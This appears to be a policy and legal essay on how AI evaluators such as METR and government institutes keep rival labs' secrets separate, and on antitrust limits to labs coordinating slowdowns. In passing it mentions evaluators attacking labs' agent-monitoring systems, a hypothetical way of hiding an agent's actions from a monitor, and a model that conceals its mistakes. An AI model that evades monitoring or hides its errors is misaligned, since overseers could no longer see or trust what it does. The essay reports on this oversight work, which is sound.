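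Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from its evaluation. This prevents a shareholder from going easy on the company, but it is less useful for protecting secrets. An employee who owns shares in OpenAI might have the most to gain from leaking Anthropic's results, yet the rule, read literally, would remove that employee only from evaluations of OpenAI. Apollo could fix this by extending the rule to shares in any competing lab.

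Apollo takes payment for its work but accepts no investments or miscellaneous grants from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. While it keeps this rule, it can't accept an investment like Meta's in Scale AI. It also refuses fees that depend on results, which protects the accuracy of its findings but has little to do with leaks. METR takes no fees, turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

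### What testers sign

Labs also impose their own conditions on evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt defines confidential information as anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, suppliers or research, as well as the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. The tester may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI and may not disclose it to anyone else.

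The limit on use goes further than a ban on disclosure. Suppose a tester discovers that an unreleased OpenAI model hides its mistakes when it summarises a long task, and writes a test for this behaviour. If the tester ran the same test on an Anthropic model, Anthropic might learn nothing about OpenAI, but the tester would still be using the information for another client. A separate excerpt lets testers use their work for non-commercial research, provided they reveal nothing confidential without permission and OpenAI approves any publication in writing. A non-profit could perhaps rely on this to reuse the test, but a firm that charges other labs for testing might not be able to, because its use would be commercial. The excerpts are only illustrations, so a particular evaluator may have negotiated different terms.

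Another excerpt lifts the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. It also exempts information that the tester developed independently, if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's secrets. To rely on that exemption, an evaluator needs a separate team for each lab and records to prove that it kept the teams apart. The contract gives evaluators a reason besides antitrust law to build a firewall.

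OpenAI can waive these protections because the secrets are its own. This is normal in a confidentiality agreement, but it still allows collusion. If a lab asked its evaluator to tell a rival that it would postpone a model as long as the rival did the same, the evaluator would not breach confidence, because the lab had consented. A rule against collusion would have to forbid the message even if the lab consented. The excerpts also contain no promise by OpenAI not to ask testers about their other clients. An evaluator could reasonably ask every lab for such a promise.

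Evaluators do not seem to have a common standard for keeping one client's secrets from another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include several leading labs, expects outside assessors to receive only the information they need, keep to confidentiality agreements and control access to what they learn. But its 2025 report describes these as current and emerging practices, because prescribed standards do not yet exist. The report lists protocols for sharing findings without exposing commercial secrets as work still to be done.

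Other guidance deals mainly with how to run a test and report the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for third-party evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers setting objectives, choosing tests, and designing, running and debugging them. METR's *Careers* page describes STREAM and AEF-1, which METR helped to develop, as standards for evaluation methodology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out how labs should report their tests for chemical and biological dangers, to make those reports more open.

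The government institutes have not yet settled what evaluators should share, according to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as dangerous datasets and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. These exceptions would prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data, but they would not cover a purely commercial secret such as a release date.

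### How METR reported on four rivals at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four competitors in a single document, which made it harder to keep their information separate than in an ordinary evaluation. METR had planned it as part of a series on whether the industry as a whole poses a near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems (METR 2025). Such an assessment needs information from every company, but the evaluator doesn't have to share one company's information with another before publication.

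METR wrote Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a private report each, so every company could discuss its own weaknesses with METR without seeing anyone else's. When approving the release of its non-public facts, a company could remove a fact or make it anonymous. In a group of four, anonymity protects a company much less than removal does. If a report states that three of the four companies record everything their AI agents do, the company that doesn't will know that all three of its rivals do. Each of the others will know that one of its rivals doesn't, and may be able to work out which from public documents.

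A company could leave without an announcement until it approved the publication of its non-public information. METR offered this partly to protect its working relationships. The option also let each company decide whether to stay without worrying about how leaving would look if its rivals stayed. The disadvantage is that readers of the public report would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

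Under the agreements, each company controlled only the release of its own secrets and had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. A veto would have caused more trouble with four companies than with one, because each could have objected to passages about the others, and METR might have had to carry objections between them until all four accepted the same text.

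A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It told them it was not asking for approval, but it corrected small errors and added some information in response to their comments. Each company could therefore read about its rivals up to a week before the public could. This probably mattered little, because the companies had already approved the release of their non-public information and the assessment had ended about two months earlier. METR could have avoided the head start by sending each company only the passages about itself, but the companies would then have had less chance to spot mistakes in METR's conclusions about the industry.

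METR's reluctance to invite comparisons between the companies was unusual, because evaluators routinely compare models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats comparison as one of the three usual purposes of an evaluation, and praises METR's measurements of how long a task different models can complete. Competitors can run their own tests on released models, so a comparison of those models tells them little they could not find out themselves. But a ranking of the four companies' internal models would have shown each company how far ahead or behind it was.

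Some people at METR still had to know about more than one company to combine the findings. METR also moved information between projects. An Anthropic employee had separately arranged for METR to attack some of Anthropic's internal systems, and METR included the results in the industry report. Anthropic was the company involved in both projects, so no rival's secret was shared, but this shows that the separation between METR's projects depends on its judgement about which ones to combine.

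Of these steps, the separate private reports and the approval of non-public facts did the most to stop information from spreading between the labs. The lack of a veto mainly helped prevent negotiation among them. Sending the full draft to everyone was the weakest part of the design, though it probably did little harm. METR thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

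### Auditors, lawyers and merging companies

Other professions have worked for competing clients for much longer than AI evaluators have. The American accountants' professional code prohibits accountants from disclosing a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent, except in cases such as a valid subpoena. The code does not generally forbid one partner from auditing two competitors, so a company that objects has to arrange for a different partner or hire another firm.

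Auditors have cooling-off periods to keep them from becoming too friendly with a client's managers, not to keep one client's information from another. The partner who leads the audit of an American public company must step aside after five years and stay away from that client for another five. The rule would not stop the partner from moving straight to the client's main competitor.

Lawyers have stricter rules about conflicts, but acting for two business competitors in unrelated matters is not usually a conflict. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, generally treat one lawyer's conflict as a conflict for the whole firm. When a lawyer changes firms, the model rules let the new firm act against that lawyer's former client if it sets up a screen, so that the lawyer takes no part in the matter and gets no share of the fee from it. The firm gives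 the former client a written description of the screen, and the client can ask the firm to certify that it is working. Some states allow screening only in limited circumstances.

An evaluator could copy most of this, but notifying clients would be awkward. If METR told a lab that a researcher who had tested its model was about to test a rival's, the lab would learn that the rival had a model ready for testing, which METR's codenames are meant to hide. METR could instead notify the lab after the rival released its model. The warning would be less useful by then, but the lab could still ask what precautions METR had taken.

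A court can reject a firewall as inadequate, as the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did in the English case *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998). The accountancy firm KPMG had investigated financial matters for Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei in connection with a lawsuit. In 1998 it agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired, trace money that had left the agency. KPMG assigned different staff and set up an information barrier, but the Lords stopped it from doing the work. They held that KPMG had to show there was no real risk that the prince's secrets would get out, and that a barrier created for the occasion, within one department whose staff were used to working together, was not enough.

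In the KPMG case, the prince and the agency were in a dispute, so the danger was greater than it would be between two companies that only compete. METR's barriers are also permanent, which would count in its favour. But METR is small, much more like a single KPMG department than a large firm with offices in several cities. Its website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and six METR employees have had access inside Anthropic since October.

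Mergers offer evaluators the best example of how to handle rivals' information under competition law. Competitors that plan to merge need to study each other's business, but they must keep competing until the deal closes. They often give the most sensitive data to a clean team, which may include outside consultants, and antitrust lawyers check the team's summaries before managers see them. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011), a US appeals court ruled for two health insurers that had exchanged information before merging, partly because the price information was mainly averages and outside lawyers had controlled the exchange.

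Merging companies use a clean team to stay within competition law, so they can't simply consent to more sharing. But an auditor's duty of confidence no longer applies if the client agrees to the disclosure, and the same is usually true of a lawyer's. METR's pilot resembled a clean team in some ways, since METR held the raw information and the companies saw only what their rivals had approved. METR could complete the resemblance by forbidding its staff to pass one lab's plans to another, even with permission, and by having a lawyer review anything it tells one lab about the others.

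### What the published rules leave out

Neither METR's account of its measures nor Apollo's norms include a rule about one researcher testing two rivals' models in succession. The question comes up regularly. For example, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, each carried out in partnership with the developer.

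The same question arises when evaluators have deeper access. METR's *Updates* describes two projects in which researchers attacked the systems a lab uses to watch its AI agents. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR's published measures would have allowed the same METR employee to do both.

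That would have had advantages, because someone who has already broken one monitoring system will probably be better at breaking the next. But the employee would also have known in detail how the first lab protects itself and which of its defences failed. Access controls on the old files would not have helped, because the employee would not have needed to open them.

A fixed cooling-off period would be hard for a small organisation to staff. If researchers had to wait six months between rivals, METR would have needed entirely different people for its June and September evaluations. A more practical rule might depend on what the researcher had learned. Someone who had only tested a model could start evaluating a rival once the model was on sale, because most of what they knew would then be public or easy to check. Someone who had seen training methods or spending plans might have to wait a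 year or more. Neither organisation's published rules include a waiting period before an employee takes a job at a lab.

Outside checks cover evaluators' security better than they cover the separation between clients. METR hires outsiders to test its security at least once a year and has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which requires an accountant to examine a company's controls over its data. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type II report, which Apollo was working towards in late 2025, also covers whether they operated properly over several months.

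These examinations can show whether a researcher was able to open the wrong file, but not what the researcher told a lab's staff in conversation. Written rules can also fail by accident, as they did when sensitive output got into METR's database for public models. An outside reviewer could compare METR's staff assignments with its access records and interview some of the researchers each year. The labs would also have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should probably work for none of them.

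### What secrecy costs the public

The rules that keep one lab's secrets from another also keep them from everyone else. A METR researcher who has seen several labs' unreleased models might know that a newspaper has badly misjudged how advanced they are, but isn't allowed to use that knowledge to correct it. Outsiders who know much less can speculate freely. METR can say more in official communications, but it needs the labs' approval to include any non-public facts.

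METR says that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported the main claims of its industry report, often with no note in the text. METR had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. The published report assesses the industry but gives readers little help in deciding which of the four companies was handling the risks worst.

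METR attributes these omissions largely to its need for good relationships with the companies, which decide whether to give it access. Antitrust law does not explain most of them. A public comparison also differs from the reports that Agri Stats sold only to processors, because customers could use it to choose a safer product. A lab that did badly in the comparison might then try harder to catch up. If METR avoids comparisons to keep the labs' cooperation, it may slightly reduce competition over safety, though it also keeps the labs from learning about each other's internal models.

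An evaluator can partly make up for a lab's secrecy by reading the secret material and telling the public whether it matters. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, so METR could see what Anthropic planned to redact. METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on a later model and published both reviews, each with an appendix on the review process and how the two reviews differ.

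The industry report used a similar method. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It called a statement with such exceptions "qualified", a word auditors use when they approve a company's accounts except for a particular problem. These statements let a lab keep a training method secret while readers learn whether the omission affects the findings. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, which METR admits was subjective.

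Secrecy between clients can also delay repairs. METR attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses in each. If an evaluator finds a flaw at one lab and suspects that another has it too, warning the second lab could prevent an accident. But under terms like OpenAI's, the evaluator would need written permission to pass on what it found. Labs could give that permission in advance for security flaws, as long as the warning left out the first lab's name and anything about its products or plans. With so few labs, the recipient might still guess the name.

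## What changes when the evaluator is a government body

A government institute that tests several labs' models learns much the same secrets as METR, but different laws apply to it. In the United States, nobody can sue the institute under the Sherman Act, but labs don't gain that immunity by working with it. An official who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. Several proposals in Congress would change what the labs may tell each other.

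### The institutes' agreements with labs

CAISSI, an American institute called CAISI until 2026, has agreements with five competing labs. It has renegotiated the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Officials can test models before and after release and, according to NIST, can do so in classified facilities. One aim is to keep the government informed about international competition in AI, so officials have a reason to assess how capable a lab's models are as well as how dangerous. NIST's announcement includes no confidentiality terms, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISSI may use one lab's secrets when it tests another lab's model.

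Britain has published more. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the AI Security Institute (AISI) priority access to the company's most advanced models. The two sides also exchange information about what the models can do, including signs that progress is speeding up. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. It has a clause on personal data but none on trade secrets, though a separate contract may cover them. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* mentions a new programme for sharing technical information only as a possibility, and it isn't binding either.

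AISI also does joint research with Google DeepMind, one of the companies it tests. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, and one of the first topics is how to monitor a model's chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A researcher who worked on both projects would have trouble keeping what they learned on one from influencing their work on the other.

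The two institutes have shared some findings with each other. Their governments agreed in April 2024 to exchange information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Later that year the institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results together. AISI has since praised its collaboration with the American institute on the two companies' safeguards, without saying which findings they exchange. In May 2026 Britain also agreed to share information on frontier capabilities with Australia's institute, as the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* reports. Information that a lab gives to one government may therefore reach all three, but it would reach a rival lab only if an official passed it back to a company.

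### The agency is immune but the labs are not

The Sherman Act applies to every "person" who restrains trade. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to monopolise their production. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Postal Service was not liable under the Act because it is part of the United States government, which is not a "person" under the Act. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the same reasoning protects it. Congress can remove this protection, as it did in 2006 for the services in which the Postal Service competes with private carriers.

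Companies that deal with an agency don't share its immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), large oil companies had bought surplus petrol from small refiners to keep it from pushing down prices in the Midwest. They argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that the companies would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it. Congress had created a procedure for approving such plans, and the companies had not obtained approval through it.

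If a CAISI official relayed promises of a joint delay between labs, the labs could be liable for the agreement even though the official's agency was not. The Justice Department might hesitate to prosecute an arrangement that another department organised, but customers and state governments could still sue.

A government hub gives each lab a better innocent explanation for its conduct. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. A company has good reasons to agree to such a request whatever its competitors do. That explanation would be much weaker if officials had told OpenAI that a rival would hold back its own model only if OpenAI did the same.

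Lobbying is protected from antitrust liability even when its purpose is to hurt competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would harm long-distance lorry firms, using material that seemed to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that asking the government for a law does not violate the Sherman Act. The main exception is sham lobbying, such as filing baseless objections to a rival's licence just to delay it.

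This protection doesn't apply in the same way to influencing a private body. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying. Labs that jointly press CAISI for a particular safety standard therefore have more protection from antitrust claims than labs that jointly press a private evaluator for it.

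A legal command protects a company because it leaves the company no choice. Just Security reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. Anthropic could obey them without a rival's agreement. Courts are more cautious about protecting companies that coordinate under a regulator's supervision without an order. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit against banks that had cooperated in selling new shares, because the securities regulator supervised the practice closely and a lawsuit would have conflicted with its rules. CAISI has no comparable power over the labs, whose agreements with it are voluntary. A state can also shield companies, but under *California Liquor Dealers v. Midcal* (1980) it must have clearly adopted the restraint as its policy and must actively supervise it.

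The government's early review of models shows how these rules apply. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government asks labs for 30 days, and Just Security mentions reports that officials had considered 90. The labs could lawfully ask Congress together for a compulsory 90-day review, and could all obey the law if it passed. Any one of them could also offer CAISSI 90 days on its own. But if the labs promised each other to wait 90 days, that would be a horizontal agreement to delay their products, and approval from CAISSI's staff would not excuse it.

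Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does let the government organise such an agreement. The president can authorise officials to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. It is unclear whether a joint delay of AI models would qualify, but an approved agreement would at least have the formal authority that the oil companies lacked.

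### Public bodies in Britain

Britain's Competition Act 1998 applies to a public body only when it acts as an "undertaking" by carrying on an economic activity. Even then, the government can't be fined.

The closest precedent is probably *Diego Calì v SEPG* (1997), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a private company that monitored pollution in the port of Genoa under a public mandate. The court held that protecting the environment in this way was a task of the state and not an economic activity, even though ships had to pay for the service. AISI tests models to protect the public, so it would probably fall outside the Competition Act too. The Act would still apply to the labs, and so would the British test for passing information through a go-between.

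The Act also excludes agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement. A minister can exclude others by order if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate on stock and opening hours during the pandemic, though not on prices. It could use the same power to let labs coordinate a delay without a new Act of Parliament, but the exclusion would apply only under British law.

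### What officials may reveal

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or similar confidential information without legal authority. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison, and the employee must be fired. Private evaluators rely on contracts and internal barriers, and breaching these usually isn't punishable by prison.

The Act has some gaps. It covers federal employees and only a few categories of outsiders, so a contractor who helps CAISSI may be bound only by a confidentiality agreement. It probably does not stop officials from sharing information with another agency when their work requires it. Labs also can't sue under it. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that only the government can enforce the Act, though a company can ask a court to block an agency's decision to release its information. And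 because the Act protects the owner of a secret, it does little to prevent collusion if the owner wants a rival to hear it.

Journalists and competitors can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy. The owner need not show that disclosure would seriously harm it. A lab's planned release date should meet this standard if CAISI has promised to protect it.

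CAISSI's test results are less protected from disclosure because the institute produces them itself. In *Bloomberg v. Federal Reserve* (2010), an appeals court refused to apply the exemption to records of loans the central bank had made, since the bank had not obtained that information from anyone else. A court might treat CAISSI's test scores similarly, unless publishing them would reveal something the lab had supplied. The government could still withhold the scores on other grounds, for example if they were classified.

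An agency can also use one company's secrets to judge another's product. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data, and the law let the agency use one maker's data to review a competitor's application. Monsanto challenged this, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted without that promise. A lab that shares its methods with CAISI would be wise to get a written promise that covers use as well as disclosure.

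In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that somebody gave the government in confidence, if releasing it would let that person sue. The Act also protects trade secrets and commercial interests, but officials must weigh that protection against the public interest in disclosure.

Britain seems to have no close equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers subjects such as defence and intelligence, so it might apply to a method for making a weapon, but not normally to a lab's launch date. An official who leaked the date would break the Civil Service Code and could lose their job, and the lab could sue for breach of confidence. The rules on jobs after government are more useful here, because officials may need approval to join a company if they know commercially sensitive information about its competitors, and the government can make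 them wait before starting.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

Secrecy rules make it hard for anyone to warn a second lab about a flaw found at the first. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed removing one of the obstacles. They introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, labs could share information and help each other without violating antitrust law, if they did so in good faith and to deal with one of six risks:

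- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of these dangers
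- unauthorised access that could lead to one of them, or that benefits one of the four countries

The bill protects exchanges between "non-Federal entities", a term it borrows from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law's definition includes companies and non-profits, so it would cover METR, Apollo Research and Accenture. The bill also lists evaluating and testing among the purposes it protects. CAISI does not qualify because it is a federal body, but it doesn't need the exemption because antitrust law already doesn't apply to it. The definition also excludes foreign governments, so AISI would not qualify either. A warning passed between labs through AISI would be harder to fit within the bill than one passed through METR.

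Suppose METR found a way to hide an AI agent's actions from Anthropic's monitoring system and warned OpenAI. The bill would probably protect the warning from an antitrust claim, since the flaw could reduce people's ability to control the agent. The bill would not release METR from its promise of secrecy, because it changes only antitrust law. OpenAI could use the warning only for security and would need reasonable internal controls to prevent any other use. If METR added the date of Anthropic's next launch, the bill would probably not protect that part. It also rules out exchanges of price or cost information, which might include what a lab spends on computing power.

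The bill would also protect agreements between labs to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce one of the risks. "Exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve another purpose. An earlier version, which the Congressional Record (2026) printed on 13 July, protected only the exchange of information or help to coordinate a delay, and not the agreement itself.

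Before a delay, the labs would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they meant to reduce and what they planned to restrict. They would not need approval or have to wait for an answer. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn why several new models were late. In court, the labs would have to prove their good faith and purpose. Even with that proof, a judge could stop the delay if the attorney general showed that it would probably increase the overall risk, perhaps by letting a less careful foreign lab catch up.

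The Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the Just Security article, advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Its members point out that government guidance in 2014 encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats was not enough, and Congress had to pass the 2015 law. They also cite Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter "distillation", in which a lab trains its own model on a rival's output. His testimony is better evidence than the off-the-record remarks by lab employees that the article also relies on. But the article accepts that rivalry may hold the labs back too, and a lab has commercial reasons to keep its weaknesses to itself.

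The bill's progress is unclear. Schiff and Banks had offered the July version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the Senate set it aside without a vote. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There is no public sign that the exemption has become law. Even the 2015 law on which Schiff and Banks modelled their bill depends on a temporary extension that expires on 11 December, as *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) explains.

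### The request for a waiver

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thought coordination on the pace of AI would need a waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. Four consumers quoted both men in a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The complaint relies on public statements, so it is weak evidence that the companies agreed to a slowdown, but it shows that even discussing one openly can lead to a lawsuit.

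Officials were unsympathetic to the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for one while also asking for more safety rules, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than an exemption for talks. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading labs want to keep smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

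In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) does not name the experts or count their answers, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

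One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The second expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because officials can update guidance more easily as the technology changes. A third thought the major developers had already shown that they don't put safety first, and wanted the government to regulate them directly. At least one expert would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

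Several commentators have suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, and that the law on research joint ventures generally requires more formal contracts than fast-moving safety work allows. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* is more optimistic, arguing that the existing options leave labs more room than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The Mercatus Center has asked the antitrust agencies to cover safety testing in their new guidance on collaboration.

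Guidance would work for most contacts between labs and an evaluator, which are probably lawful already. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because it doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, who brought the September suit. The Schiff-Banks bill would give the labs a defence against such a suit, but they would still have to prove it in court.

### Bills that would create federal evaluations

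If the law set the limits, labs would have less need to agree on them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for a federal system of evaluations that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but the proposals differ on who would do the testing.

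| Proposal | Who would test | Main power over the labs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before its release | Not law |
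| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the labs | Can set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would be officials, so the immunity and secrecy rules for federal bodies would apply to them. A lab that slowed down because the regulator told it to would be obeying the law, and nobody could infer an agreement with its rivals from that alone. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

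The other two proposals would leave the testing to outside organisations. As with the EU code, a court could infer little from several labs choosing the same evaluator. But a private organisation is not part of the government just because the law requires its work, so Section 1 would still apply to it if it relayed promises between labs.

Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven, including one that would require outside audits, had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

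## Applying the law to an evaluator that tests and reports

A private evaluator lacks the immunity of a federal agency, so its legal position depends largely on what it tells its clients. Suppose one evaluator tests unreleased models for three competing labs, A, B and C, under separate contracts. It could report to each lab in confidence, publish a report about all three, advise B using what it learned at A, or tell B when A will release its next model. The risk under Section 1 rises in roughly that order.

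### Separate confidential reports

If each lab sees only its own results, there is no rim. A lab wants to learn about its model's faults before its customers do, and would want this even if neither of the other labs hired an evaluator. The three labs may know that they share an evaluator, but the guitar makers knew much more than that about each other and still won their case. The evaluator holds sensitive information about all three labs, but none of it reaches a rival.

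Each contract is still a vertical agreement, and a plaintiff could try to show that it harms competition. That would be difficult unless the contract included an additional term, such as a promise by the evaluator not to test for a fourth lab, D. If customers expect an outside test and few organisations can do one, D could complain that the contract shut it out of the market. If A, B and C had agreed among themselves to demand the promise, D could accuse them of a boycott and accuse the evaluator of knowingly joining it.

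An evaluator's schedule can also hint at when a rival will release a model. If the evaluator has only one team and tells B that the team is busy in May, B can guess that A or C has a model coming. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* largely avoided this problem. METR assessed all four companies in the same four weeks and designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model, so the timing revealed little about launch dates.

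### A public report on all three labs

A joint report requires each lab to let the evaluator publish some facts about it, and each lab knows that the others are doing the same. A plaintiff could call this an agreement to exchange information. The claim would be fairly strong if A had consented only on condition that B and C did too, much as Agri Stats required processors to submit their own data in order to receive data from others. It would be weak if each lab had decided separately, because a lab that refused could still read the published report.

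The plaintiff might reply that no lab would let its rivals read about its weaknesses unless they took the same risk. The lab would then be acting against its own interest, which is a plus factor. But a lab may also want to reassure regulators and large customers, and it can do that alone. If a court found an agreement to exchange information, the labs and the evaluator could all be liable, but the plaintiff would normally also have to prove harm to competition.

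The safety zone that the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission withdrew in 2023 is a rough test for METR's report. Their *Enforcement Policy on Provider Participation in Exchanges of Price and Cost Information* set out its conditions.

| Old condition | *Frontier Risk Report* | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | METR ran it | Yes |
| Data more than three months old | The window closed on 16 March 2026 and the report appeared on 19 May, 64 days later | No |
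| At least five contributors to each statistic | Four companies took part | No |
| No contributor above 25% of a statistic | Possible only if all four counted equally | Barely, at best |
| Nobody can identify a participant's data | Companies could anonymise facts, but some findings concerned Anthropic by name | Not entirely |

The window opened on 16 February, so only data from its first few days was at least three months old at publication. METR would have had to wait until mid-June for the rest to reach that age. Three labs, as in the example, could not meet the 25% condition, because at least one would always supply a third or more of any statistic.

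These failures do not make the report unlawful. The zone covered surveys of health care prices and pay, whereas METR wrote about what AI agents could do and how companies monitored them. Even for prices, the agencies did not treat an exchange as illegal just because it fell outside the zone. They weighed its likely harm to competition against its benefits. They also said that public surveys the competitors had not started might raise no concern, since buyers could use the results. METR's report is closer to that kind of survey than to a private exchange.

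Meeting every condition would not guarantee safety now either. The Justice Department considered the policy "overly permissive" on information sharing and withdrew it partly for that reason, according to the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*.

### What a lab can work out from an average

The requirement for five contributors helps prevent a company from working out a rival's data from an average, as Agri Stats' two-company averages allowed. Suppose the evaluator scores the safeguards of two labs, A and B, from 0 to 100 and publishes only the mean. If the mean is 60 and B scored 70, B can calculate that A scored 2 × 60 − 70 = 50.

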